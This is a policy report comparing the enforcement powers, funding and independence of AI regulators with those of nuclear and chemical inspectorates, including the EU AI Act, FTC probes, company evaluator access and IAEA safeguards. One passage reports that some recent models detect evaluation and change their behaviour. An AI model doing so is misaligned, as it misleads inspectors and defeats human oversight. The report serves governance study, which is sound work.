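The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from a model's provider. If these are not enough, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider may have to give access to the model through a programming interface, or to its source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model or take it off the European market.

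Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined €300 million, more than three times the OPCW's annual budget. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the rules on the model itself, refusing access or giving misleading information. Companies can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice.

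Under the act's timetable, providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It is too early to tell how readily the Commission will use its enforcement powers. They apply to models that companies place on the European market, so a model a company keeps for its own use may fall outside them.

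The EU's scientific panel on AI can send the Commission a formal alert about a model that seems dangerous, which can lead to an evaluation. The UN panel may have equally good experts, but it has no enforcement body to alert.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used existing consumer protection law to investigate AI companies. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had sent Anthropic and OpenAI subpoenas, which are legal orders to supply evidence. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The FTC has less power to punish than to investigate, because it generally cannot fine a company for a first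 deceptive practice unless the company has also broken a specific rule or an earlier order.

Other American regulators can keep a product off the market until they are satisfied with it. Companies need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell AI-based medical devices, so they have to produce the evidence, whereas the FTC has to look for it. The FDA had cleared more than 1,250 such devices by early 2025 (Rost, 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*), and it can also order recalls and withdraw authorisation. IAEA staff have no comparable power. Under the agency's older safeguards rules, they may not even ask a state to stop building or running a plant without an explicit Board decision.

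A single government can act quickly. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreign users' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Exporters must register in advance until the government issues a final list, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*. By contrast, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls on arms and sensitive technology, decide by consensus. Wasil and colleagues note accusations that Russia has single-handedly blocked updates to the group's control lists.

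### What companies control without any law

An AI company owns its models, runs most of the tests on them and holds the results. Outsiders see only what the company decides to share, unless a legal order requires it to disclose more.

Trade secrecy can prevent even a court from checking how a company's program works. Rost describes a Wisconsin case about COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will offend again. The state's Supreme Court could not check the program's method because it was a trade secret. The judges still allowed its use, but they required written warnings about its limits and barred courts from letting its score determine a sentence. COMPAS is a fairly simple statistical model that an expert could have assessed if the company had disclosed its method.

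Disclosure may help less with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Rost points out that some recent models can detect that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, so even an inspector with full legal access could get a misleading result. Nuclear inspectors do not have this problem with uranium. The risk of misleading results is a good reason to doubt that access alone is enough, but access is still worth having, because testers who cannot examine a model closely are even less likely to notice that it behaves differently under test.

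Agreements two companies made in 2026 show how access by consent works. In October, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, likens them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

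In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Such access may go deeper than anything an international body could negotiate. An IAEA inspector does not get an employee's view of a nuclear plant. Redactions are not unusual either, since the additional protocol also lets a state protect commercial secrets during an inspection. But under the protocol, this protection must not stop the agency from doing the checks it needs, and a state that refuses may have to answer to the agency's Board. METR has no such board to which it can refer Anthropic. The comparison with bank examiners is imperfect for the same reason, since examiners are in the bank by law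 and the bank cannot make them leave.

In April 2026, four months before the European Commission's powers took effect, Rost called voluntary commitments by AI companies "the actually operative governance mechanism" for the most capable systems. That is still a fair description of the testing that companies allow before they release a model, most of which depends on their consent.

### How political scientists measure authority

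Reading laws one by one becomes unmanageable for dozens of bodies, so Liesbet Hooghe, Gary Marks and colleagues built a dataset of 76 international organisations covering 1950 to 2010. The dataset, described in *Measuring International Authority* (2017), draws on treaties, rules of procedure and similar documents to record who makes each kind of decision, such as admitting or suspending members, amending the treaty, setting the budget and making policy.

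They then gave each organisation separate scores for delegation and pooling. Delegation is the authority that states hand to bodies outside their direct control, such as a secretariat that drafts the budget or a court that settles disputes. Pooling is the authority that states exercise together, so that a majority can bind a member that disagrees. An organisation scores higher on pooling if it decides by majority vote and its decisions bind members without each having to ratify them.

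Hooghe, Marks and colleagues found that the authority members give a secretariat varies separately from the authority they give to majority votes. An organisation may have an active secretariat while every member keeps a veto, or a weak secretariat while members regularly outvote one another. A single score for "strength" would hide this difference. Both kinds of authority grew on average over the period studied. The EU stands out for how much its members have delegated.

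The dataset measures authority as written in formal rules, so a rule that states never use can count as much as one they use every week. It also has no category for the right to enter a site, which matters more to an inspectorate than the procedure for admitting new members. Its distinction is still useful for comparing the IAEA with the OPCW.

The OPCW has a stronger right of entry than the IAEA, although its regular budget is less than a fifth the size. When an OPCW member requests a challenge inspection, the inspected state cannot veto it, but the organisation's staff cannot start one themselves, and no member has ever requested one. The IAEA can call for a special inspection without waiting for a complaint from another state, but it needs the inspected state's agreement to get into additional places.

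## Theories of how resources give influence, and the statistical tests

Comparing two bodies, such as the OPCW and the IAEA, cannot show how much influence a stronger right of entry or a bigger budget adds. Political scientists have looked for patterns across dozens of organisations and thousands of projects, and several of their theories can be tested against the data. They have mainly studied aid agencies, development banks and trade organisations. There are too few technology inspectorates to compare in this way, so the findings apply to them only by analogy.

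### States control a secretariat through its money

The usual starting point is principal-agent theory, which deals with cases where one party (the principal) hands a task to another who knows the work better (the agent). A builder, for example, can cut corners where the homeowner cannot see. In an international body, the governments are the principals and the secretariat is the agent.

Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023), in *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*, give three reasons why the staff of international organizations keep some freedom from governments. Their mandate deliberately leaves them room to solve problems, governments often disagree about whether to discipline them, and governments depend on papers the staff write. Governments try to limit this freedom by choosing the head of the secretariat, demanding reports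 and attaching conditions to money. If money gives control, a secretariat should behave differently when the terms of its funding change.

The terms on which members give money may matter as much as the amount. In *Money and multilateralism*, Graham (2015) argues that funding rules are part of how states govern an organisation. In the hypothetical body with four members and a budget of €10 million, member B pays €3.75 million and has one vote in four on how to spend the total. If B gives another €5 million for a single purpose, it alone decides how a third of the body's €15 million is used.

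Graham's main case is the United Nations, which used to rely mainly on mandatory contributions and now relies disproportionately on restricted voluntary ones. As a result, each donor settles the terms for its own money and the members decide less as a group, which Graham calls "an increasingly bilateral United Nations". This history shows a change in who decides, but not what the staff would have done with unrestricted money.

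Rich states seem to choose whichever method of control is open to them. Graham and Serdaru (2020), in *Power, Control, and the Logic of Substitution in Institutional Design*, compared climate funds. Funds attached to development banks use weighted votes, which give some states more say than others. In the UN system, where norms of equality are strong, wealthy states pursued rules that let them earmark their contributions freely. The IAEA's General Conference also gives every member one vote, so by the same reasoning we would expect donors to play a large role in work that rich members value more than others do. Nuclear security, which relies mostly on donors, may be an example.

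Graham (2017), in *The institutional design of funding rules at international organizations*, argues that states that liked the UN, rather than governments hostile to it, pushed its economic development institutions towards donor-controlled money. These states wanted the UN to do more, so they had reason to offer donors control. This complicates almost every statistic on resources and influence, because a well-funded body may succeed for the same reasons that it attracted the money.

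Ege and Bauer (2017), in *How Financial Resources Affect the Autonomy of International Public Administrations*, followed the finances and staffing of 15 UN agencies over time. Agencies that received more voluntary money employed more people. But the more an agency depended on this money, the smaller its share of permanent staff became in the following years. People on short contracts may be more reluctant to annoy a donor, though contract figures don't measure this. Some of the pattern may also reflect the agencies' work, since emergencies attract donations and require temporary staff whether or not donors want control.

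Earmarking is probably more dangerous for a regulator than for an aid agency. Daugirdas (2021), in *Funding Global Governance*, a legal analysis, argues that earmarking poses a particular risk to setting standards and to judging whether member states have behaved properly. While a donor has little reason to want the vaccines it pays for to fail, it may want the inspections it pays for to be lenient if it is among the states being inspected.

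### Earmarking buys control at the price of performance

Earmarked money grew from almost none of development organisations' resources in 1990 to about half by 2020. Heinzel and colleagues expected this to harm the organisations' work, because staff who write reports for donors have less time to rescue troubled projects.

Heinzel and colleagues collected 7,571 projects that five development organisations, including the World Bank, had approved between 1990 and 2020. For the World Bank, they used the Bank's own evaluators' ratings, from 1 to 6, of how well its staff did their part. After allowing for country, sector and year, they found that earmarked projects scored 0.06 points lower on average, equivalent to one earmarked project in 17 losing a whole point.

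Earmarking had a much larger effect on costs. Among roughly 3,100 World Bank projects, earmarked ones cost about 1.5 times as much to supervise as comparable projects paid for from core funds. For investment projects, the Bank seems to have spent extra staff time to keep quality up, so part of the harm from earmarking was higher costs rather than lower ratings.

The main threat to this result is that donors may earmark money for projects they favour for political reasons, which might have gone badly under any kind of funding. To address this, the researchers used donors' preference for some types of World Bank loan over others. They predicted earmarking from the share of earmarked projects within each loan type in a given year, and found that predicted earmarking also went with lower marks. The method assumes that loan types affect performance only through earmarking. They are known to affect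 it in other ways, so the researchers also adjusted for how well the Bank performed in other projects.

Earmarked projects scored lower at four of the five organisations, but the difference was statistically significant only at the World Bank and the African Development Bank. Earmarking seems to have made the World Bank's own work more expensive and slightly worse, but the researchers detected no effect on project outcomes.

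Most earmarked money added to core funding rather than replacing it, so a secretariat that refused conditional money might end up with less, even though donors could get better value by giving the same sum without conditions. The IAEA faces this choice between accepting conditions and risking less money for its unfunded work. Its inspectors also write reports for donors, but nobody has measured whether the burden is as heavy as it is for a development bank.

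### Expertise gives influence that money does not

Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore, in *Rules for the World* (2004), trace much of the power of international staff to their standing as experts. They argue that staff need to be seen to serve a worthwhile purpose "in an impartial and technocratic way". If that is right, a poorly funded body could still influence a rich government that respected its advice.

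Liese, Herold and colleagues (2021), in *The heart of bureaucratic power*, surveyed officials responsible for farm or financial policy in the ministries of 121 countries and got back 362 questionnaires, a response rate of 38 per cent. The officials rated nine international bureaucracies, including those of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. They reported, on a seven-point scale, how far their unit had followed a body's advice because it considered the body an expert whose advice needed no further checking.

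The strongest predictor of expert authority was perceived impact, the belief that a body helps to solve global problems. An official whose view of a body's impact was one standard deviation higher rated its expert authority about 0.36 standard deviations higher, after adjustment for pressure, coercion and agreement with national policy. Freedom from ideological bias was a weaker predictor, at 0.14. Impartiality between countries made no detectable difference, contrary to what Barnett and Finnemore's argument would suggest.

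The survey did not ask about budgets, but Liese and colleagues compared how different officials saw the same bureaucracy in the same policy area. The IMF's budget is the same for every official surveyed, so it cannot explain why one ministry follows the IMF's advice and another does not. Influence therefore varies for reasons other than money. However, the survey does not show that a body can build a reputation for solving problems without money, and one with no funds for projects or research would probably find that difficult.

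The main weakness is that each official gave both of the answers compared in the main analysis in the same sitting. Someone who likes the IMF may rate it highly on everything, and someone who already follows its advice may persuade himself that the advice works. The researchers ran a standard test for this kind of bias and found no sign of it, though they acknowledge that the test has limits.

Officials from countries with smaller economies also tended to defer more, though only in some conditions, such as when they felt little outside pressure to follow the advice. The researchers used the size of the economy as a rough measure of how much expertise a ministry can afford. The result is discouraging for a body that hopes to influence the leading AI states and companies, which have the most expertise of their own.

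### Performance depends on independence in practice

Public choice theorists, who assume that officials pursue their own interests, expect an independent secretariat to enlarge its budget and neglect its task. Lall (2017), in *Beyond Institutional Design*, argues that governments are the greater danger. They create a body for a common purpose, then try to use it for national ones. A secretariat that can act independently of them should therefore perform better.

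His sample has 53 organisations, most working in fields such as development, health, education and humanitarian aid. He measured performance with ratings that the British, Australian, Danish, Dutch and Swedish governments had compiled. He scored each organisation's independence twice, once from its formal rules and once from what happens in practice. For the practical score, he asked the heads of the organisations whether staff propose policies, draft the budget and set the agenda, and how the governing bodies take decisions. He also counted the share of money that comes from sources other than governments.

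Each additional point of practical independence, on an index from 0 to 6, was associated with an average rating 0.11 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. An additional point of formal independence was associated with a rating only 0.02 higher, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two kinds of independence were only modestly correlated (0.35).

Staff numbers did not explain much either. Larger organisations got better ratings from the British government, but the link was no longer statistically significant once Lall took practical independence into account. Size made almost no difference to the average of all five governments' ratings.

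Two UN food agencies, the World Food Programme and the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), show how the mechanism might work. Each had about 4,000 full-time staff and almost universal membership, but among 50 organisations, the World Food Programme had the eighth-highest rating and the FAO the fifth-lowest. The FAO's Director-General formally has wide powers to propose policies and set the agenda, but committees of state delegates propose the main policies. The governing bodies decide nearly everything by consensus, although the constitution calls for votes. In the 1940s, large food producers, above all the United States, blocked a staff plan for a global food reserve because they feared it would lower prices.

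Success may also cause independence, since governments have less reason to interfere with a body that is doing well. To test for this, Lall used the technical complexity of an organisation's work to predict its independence, on the theory that governments meddle less in what they do not understand. The result held, but he concedes that he cannot rule out a direct link between technical work and good ratings. The heads of organisations also reported on their own independence, and they may feel more independent when their organisation is thriving.

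Money is still relevant despite this finding, because two of the six parts of the practical index concern where it comes from. An organisation scores higher if it earns its own income or receives donations from non-government sources. Such funding may well protect an aid agency, but a body that oversees AI companies could score higher because those companies were paying for it.

Technical complexity could both help and hinder such a body too. Few diplomats could follow a dispute about how to test an AI model, which would give the staff some freedom from governments. But the staff would have no such advantage over the companies, whose engineers would follow the dispute easily.

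### Good staff keep an organisation alive

Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, sorted 70 international economic organisations into three groups, using yearly data from 1948 to 2013. About 52 per cent were alive, about 10 per cent were dead, and the remaining 38 per cent were "zombies", which still operated but made little progress towards their goals.

An organisation counted as alive only if it met at least once a year and its members traded with one another at least as much as a standard economic model predicted. The model estimates trade from the size of the members' economies, the distance between them and ties such as a common language. An organisation counted as a zombie if it met but its members traded less than predicted.

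Gray argues that organisations stagnate when they lose the competition for able staff. She had no direct measure of staff quality, so she used the extra pay that the US State Department gives its employees for living in a difficult city. It ranged from nothing in Brussels to 25 per cent in Jakarta and 50 per cent in Freetown. The Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM put its secretariat in Georgetown when Guyana was fairly prosperous. The city later became poorer and more dangerous, and a review that CARICOM commissioned found that the secretariat no longer attracted the "cream of the crop".

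Organisations based in cities with greater hardship were less likely to be alive. At about CARICOM's level of hardship, relative to other cities in the region, an organisation was as likely to be a zombie as to be alive. Organisations whose secretariats had more independence in practice were more likely to be alive, even after Gray allowed for members' wealth, armed disputes between them and competition from similar bodies.

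The obvious objection is that hardship pay measures conditions in a city, not the quality of the staff who work there. Crime that deters good economists may also deter visiting ministers and traders. States might also choose a poor location for an organisation they do not care about. Gray replies that governments would be unlikely to rent a building and hire staff for a body they expected to fail, and that CARICOM's founders could not have foreseen Georgetown's decline. This is convincing for CARICOM, but less so for organisations that governments set up mainly for show.

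Her measure is of little use for studying the main technology bodies, which have their headquarters in Vienna, The Hague and Geneva. At the IAEA, posts stay empty because of budget limits, despite plenty of applicants. An AI body in a pleasant city might still lose staff to companies that pay more.

### A weak body can work through others

Kenneth Abbott and colleagues describe a method called orchestration, which needs little money or legal power. An international body enlists willing partners, such as national agencies, charities or professional associations, and supports them with information, endorsement or some funding. The partners then try to change the conduct of states or companies that the body cannot command. An international AI body could work this way through national AI institutes or independent testers such as METR.

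The claim would be wrong if bodies with strong partners did no better than those working alone. Lall's data can be used to test this indirectly. He scored each organisation's alliances from 0 to 4, according to how closely it worked with its partners, whether they covered the same region and subject, and whether they spent more than ten times as much as the organisation. Each additional point was associated with a score about 0.2 higher on the index of practical independence.

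That gain is modest, because even an organisation with the highest possible alliance score would have less than one additional point of independence, which is associated with a rating about 0.1 higher on the scale from 0 to 1. Partners may also prefer bodies that are already independent, in which case the alliance is partly a result of independence.

Heinzel and colleagues also used the World Bank data to look separately at co-financing, in which a donor helps to finance a project without routing its money through a trust fund at the Bank. They liken this to orchestration, because it involves less administration than giving the Bank money with conditions. Co-financed projects showed no loss of performance, but they cost more. Since the Bank is not a weak organisation, the result is better evidence about the effects of paperwork than about how a poor body could influence a rich one.

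A partner that suits an aid agency may not suit a regulator. By Lall's measure, a large AI company would be an almost perfect ally for an AI body because it works on the same subject, operates worldwide and has far more money. But the body would also be supposed to oversee that company, and studies of corporate influence give reasons to worry about such arrangements. Partners with their own legal powers, such as national regulators, would be safer, although the body would then depend on the governments behind them.

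### When a rich firm has reason to obey

Persuasion and partners may not be enough when breaking a rule is profitable. In the standard economic account of deterrence, a firm obeys if the penalty it can expect is larger than what it would gain from breaking the rule:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the rule

Suppose a company with a yearly turnover of €10 billion could gain €200 million by releasing an AI model without a safety test that the law requires. The fine is €20 million and the chance of detection is 50 per cent, so the expected penalty is €10 million and the expected net gain is €190 million. Even if the regulator caught every violation, the company would pay €20 million and keep €180 million, so a larger inspection budget would not make the violation unprofitable.

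With a bigger penalty, the same company has a financial reason to run the test even if detection is less likely. The table shows how likely detection must be for each penalty. The second row uses the EU AI Act's ceiling of 3 per cent of turnover, and the last row uses a hypothetical cost of losing the market.

| Penalty if caught | Total cost to the company | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
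| Fixed fine | €20 million | Even certain detection is not enough |
| Fine of 3 per cent of turnover | €300 million | More than 67% |
| The same fine, plus loss of the €200 million gain | €500 million | More than 40% |
| Removal from a valuable market | €2 billion | More than 10% |

Money and authority affect different parts of the condition. A regulator can spend money on inspectors to raise the chance of detection, while the law sets the penalty. A regulator with the legal power to take a product off the market may deter violations with rather few inspectors, provided the company believes the regulator would use that power.

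The company's wealth matters in two ways, although it does not appear in the formula. A larger business usually gains more from breaking a rule, while a fixed fine stays the same. A rich company can also spend money to make a penalty less likely. Suppose a company would gain €200 million by breaking a rule and faces an 80 per cent chance of a €300 million fine. The expected penalty is €240 million, so the company does better by obeying. If spending €20 million on lawyers and experts reduces the chance of a fine to 50 per cent, the expected penalty falls to €150 million. Breaking the rule then leaves the company €30 million better off on average, after paying the lawyers and experts.

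Delay also helps the company. If it expects to earn 10 per cent a year on its money, a €300 million fine that arrives after three years of appeals costs it about €225 million in today's terms. The chance of detection would then have to exceed 89 per cent instead of 67 per cent.

The condition describes incentives and does not predict what every company will do. Some firms obey because they fear for their reputation or because their managers think the rule is right. Others may misjudge the odds. The condition also fits companies better than states, since a government that wants a nuclear weapon cannot easily put a price on the gain. None of the statistical studies measures all three terms, so they cannot be used to calculate how many inspectors a given rule needs.

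### Where the findings agree and clash

Independence in practice has the best support. Lall and Gray used different measures, samples and outcomes, and both found that greater independence was associated with better results. The World Bank study also supports this, because projects under tighter donor control did slightly worse. In all three cases, governments may have given more freedom to the bodies or projects they already trusted, and the statistical corrections for this depend on assumptions that nobody can fully check.

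These results conflict with the older view that a secretariat becomes wasteful or strays from its mandate when governments loosen control. Barnett and Finnemore, for instance, describe independent bureaucracies that come to treat their own rules as ends in themselves. Each view may apply to a different kind of work. An aid agency may still feed people while ignoring its member states, but an inspectorate that does so may lose access to their sites. States also have more reason to control inspectors than a food agency, because they entrust inspectors with industrial and military secrets.

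The finding on impartiality may not apply to inspectors either. The surveyed officials were judging advice on matters such as public debt and farming, and they were mostly free to reject it. A government accused of hiding nuclear material has much more reason to question whether the inspectors are impartial.

Lall gives formal rules little weight, but institutional design may still matter. Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-making in international organizations*, also study design, but they define performance as the extent to which an organisation produces policy output. Voting rules could easily affect how many decisions a board takes without affecting how well the staff carry them out. Lall's index also leaves out an inspectorate's formal right of entry, and practical independence would be little use to inspectors if a state could lawfully refuse them entry.

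Researchers disagree about how often international organisations die. *Death of international organizations*, a statistical study of intergovernmental organisations from 1815 to 2015, finds that more than a third of those created have died. Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, writes that they very rarely die outright. Part of the difference probably comes from what each counts, since the share of organisations that die over two centuries will be higher than the share that are dead in a typical year.

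Gray's newer work distinguishes bodies whose members do not want them to act from bodies that lack the staff or skills to do what members want. More money can help the second kind, but "additional resources cannot resolve coordination failures among Member States". The IAEA's empty posts look like a lack of capacity, while the OPCW's challenge inspections seem to go unused because members do not want them.

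She also judges inactive organisations less harshly than the word "zombie" suggests. The organisation that coordinated American aid to Europe after the Second World War lost its main purpose when the aid ran out in the 1950s, but its members kept meeting. In 1961 they turned it into the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which took on economic data, country reviews and development assistance. A dormant body can preserve legal powers and experience at fairly low cost until governments want them again. The OPCW's readiness for challenge inspections may be worth paying for for the same reason.

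## What the record of nuclear inspection shows

In 1946 the United States proposed a nuclear body with far more authority than any inspectorate has had since. The International Atomic Development Authority would have owned or managed every activity that could lead to a bomb, from uranium mining to enrichment, and licensed and inspected all other nuclear activities.

The idea came from a group of advisers to the State Department that included Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the wartime bomb laboratory. They doubted that inspection could work on its own. If states ran their own enrichment plants, inspectors would have to work out what each government meant to do with the product. If only the authority could lawfully run such plants, finding a state-run plant would be enough to prove a violation. The advisers also expected a body that only policed others to attract mediocre staff,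 while one that built reactors and did research would attract good people and keep up with the technology.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the UN in June 1946, added that no state should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted governments to ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and agree on controls later, which would have required the Americans to disarm without any means of checking on others. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, would give up its weapons only once the controls were working, so the Soviet Union would have had to open its industry to foreigners while its rival still had the bomb.

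The UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American proposals in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposals also needed Soviet consent in the Security Council, which they never got. The plan failed for lack of trust, long before anyone had to fund it.

In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a more modest agency, to which the nuclear powers would hand over some uranium for peaceful use. When the IAEA opened in 1957, states kept their own plants. The agency's role as a uranium bank stayed small because countries could buy fuel and reactors directly from suppliers. It was left with inspection, which Oppenheimer's group had thought too weak on its own.

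### From declaration to the Board

Suppose a country stores plutonium powder in 100 identical cans, each holding 0.8 kg. It must first declare the store to the IAEA, describe the building and list the contents. It then reports whatever enters or leaves.

Inspectors check that the opening stock, plus arrivals, minus departures, equals what is in the store now. This is easy with cans, which inspectors can count, but harder in a factory that handles powder or liquid, because every measurement has some error. If a plant processed 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty would be 80 kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a significant quantity, roughly enough for a bomb. The IAEA says its statisticians therefore look for patterns in the discrepancies at every such plant that holds or handles more than one significant quantity.

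Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record movements. They preserve what the agency calls continuity of knowledge, so inspectors do not have to remeasure everything on each visit. In Ukraine, where the war has kept inspectors away from some facilities, remote equipment has maintained the record.

During an inspection, staff check the accounting records against the cans, examine the seals and measure some of the cans. They may also take samples for laboratory analysis. How often they inspect depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. For highly enriched uranium, the agency aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within a month.

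In Vienna, a group of staff evaluates the country as a whole. They compare its declarations with inspection results, satellite images and trade data, and map the routes by which it could obtain material for a bomb. The agency's planners class a route as near term if it would take two years or less, and assign more checks to shorter routes.

The secretariat reports its conclusions to the Board of Governors every year, and the Director General can report a serious problem separately. The Board then decides whether a state has broken its agreement and whether to inform the Security Council.

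### What more checking buys

Inspectors rarely measure all 100 cans. They choose some at random, so that the state cannot know which ones to leave intact. To steal a significant quantity, the state would have to empty and disguise ten cans, since ten hold 8 kg. The number of cans to check is:

n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

N is the number of items, d is the number the state would have to falsify, and b is the chance the agency will accept of missing all the falsified items.

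The formula follows from a simple argument. If inspectors check n cans out of N, each falsified can has a chance of about 1 − n/N of escaping. The chance that all d of them escape is therefore about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting that equal to b and solving for n gives the formula. For a 90 per cent chance of detection, b is 0.1:

n = 100 × (1 − 0.1^(1/10)) = 100 × (1 − 0.794) ≈ 21

| Chance of finding at least one falsified can | Accepted chance of missing them all (b) | Cans to check out of 100 |
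|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 7 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 21 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 26 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 37 |

*Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, by the IAEA statisticians Krieger and Burr, explains that the formula approximates an exact calculation. In this example the exact answer for 90 per cent is 20 cans, so inspectors who use the approximation make one extra measurement.

Checking 21 cans instead of 7 raises the chance of detecting cheating from 50 to 90 per cent, and checking another 16 raises it to 99 per cent. An inspectorate with little money can therefore still have a real chance of catching a cheat, and the benefit of extra money soon becomes small. Checking seven cans may be enough to deter a government that fears the consequences of exposure.

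The number of checks needed also depends on the size of the items. If each can held 8 kg, the state would need to falsify only one, and inspectors would have to check 90 of the 100 for the same 90 per cent chance of detection. If the country had 1,000 of the smaller cans, inspectors would have to check 206. The workload grows with the stock even though the amount needed for a bomb stays the same, so an inspectorate with a fixed budget becomes less likely to detect a diversion as the nuclear industry expands.

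All of this assumes that inspectors recognise a falsified can when they measure it. If they sometimes miss one, a better detector can help as much as doubling the number of inspectors. If their instrument catches only half of the falsified cans it measures, checking 21 cans gives a 67 per cent chance of detection, and they would have to check 42 to return to 90 per cent.

The formula also covers only the cans on the list. If the state makes plutonium in a plant it has never declared, inspectors could measure all 100 cans and learn nothing about that plutonium.

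### Who pays for inspections and who lends the tools

The IAEA divides its regular budget into safeguards and everything else, and members contribute different shares to each. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) proposed €172.4 million for safeguards in 2026 and €266.6 million for the rest, at an exchange rate of one dollar to one euro.

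Each member has a base rate, which the agency derives from the UN scale. The largest contributor's is 25 per cent, compared with 22 per cent at the UN. Members pay their base rate towards everything except safeguards. Poorer members used to get a large discount on safeguards, known as shielding, which the General Conference has been phasing out for about two decades. Of the 180 members, 26 pay the base rate for safeguards and 122 still count as shielded. Many of the shielded members now pay the full base rate too, and the rest pay 88 per cent of it. The other 32 members cover the shortfall.

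A member in that last category with a base rate of 0.1 per cent would owe about €267,000 for the general part. It would owe about €152,000 for safeguards, rather than the €172,000 it would owe without the discount. The discount is now small, but its history reflects a lasting disagreement over whether inspection serves everyone or mainly the states most worried about nuclear weapons.

In 2016 the safeguards department spent €29.8 million from donors in addition to its regular budget of €133.1 million, as Ilgar reported for the news agency Trend. Donors supplied nearly a fifth of the combined total. Spending from donations was 10.9 per cent higher than in 2015, mainly because of work in Iran and a project to modernise the department's computers.

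The national support programmes, which the agency's accounts leave out, were working on 281 tasks in 28 technical areas in the year to June 2025, including more than 60 on training. Experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped the agency model a secret nuclear plant, including the equipment, skills and time it would require. Few of the agency's own employees would have experience of building such a plant. The staff use the model to estimate how quickly a given country could acquire a bomb.

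Intelligence is the most sensitive resource the IAEA borrows from governments. The agency buys satellite images and reads trade records, but it has no spies and cannot intercept phone calls. Governments that can do these things decide what to pass on. Their information can help inspectors choose which building to visit, but it may be wrong, or a government may have selected it to serve its own side in a dispute. Iraq showed that the agency needs both these tips and enough expertise to test them.

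### Iraq before and after 1991

Through the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They checked the declared reactor fuel and found none missing. In other buildings at the same centre, and at sites elsewhere, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb.

Extra money would have done little about this. A larger team would have confirmed more often that the declared fuel was there. Inspectors lacked routine access to the other buildings and had no good information to justify demanding it. The agency could ask for a special inspection at an undeclared site, but had never done so.

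The budget may have mattered by limiting how often inspectors visited. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began preparing to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared fuel, hoping to make one weapon quickly. War broke out before it could finish. Inspectors normally came about every six months, which might have been too seldom to detect the diversion in time. More frequent visits would have been a fairly cheap precaution.

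After Iraq's defeat in 1991, Security Council Resolution 687 gave IAEA inspectors new legal authority to go anywhere in Iraq, remove material usable in weapons and destroy equipment. The agency worked with a new UN commission, which could use an American U-2 spy plane. An Iraqi defector and Western intelligence helped inspectors find the enrichment programme within months.

Iraq still resisted the new powers. In June 1991 Iraqi guards fired warning shots as inspectors photographed lorries carrying enrichment equipment. In September, Iraqi officials held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it would not give up documents about the weapons programme. The inspectors kept the documents, backed by the Security Council and the threat of renewed force. Few inspectorates will have that kind of support, so the success in Iraq is a poor guide to what a right of entry usually achieves.

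Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and returned in November 2002. By March 2003 the IAEA had found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. It had also established that the documents it had received from governments about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forged. The United States and its allies invaded that month. Their own search later confirmed that Iraq had not restarted the programme.

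Before 1991, therefore, the inspectors mainly lacked access and information. By 2003 they had both and reached the right conclusion, but they lacked the political backing to get the most powerful member of the Security Council to act on it.

### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA's members responded to the failure in Iraq mainly by widening inspectors' rights. In 1997 the Board approved the model Additional Protocol, which requires broader declarations from states and allows short-notice visits and environmental sampling. A swab from a wall can pick up particles of enriched uranium long after the equipment is gone, so a government concealing enrichment has to hide its past work as well as its present stock.

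In a state that has only a standard agreement, inspectors can at best conclude that the declared material is still in peaceful use. If the state also has the protocol, they may be able to conclude that there is no undeclared material either. For 2024, the IAEA reported drawing this broader conclusion for 75 countries, including Morocco for the first time. It had not finished evaluating whether another 61 countries with the protocol had undeclared material or activities. The protocol gives inspectors a chance to find a secret programme, but ruling one out can take them years.

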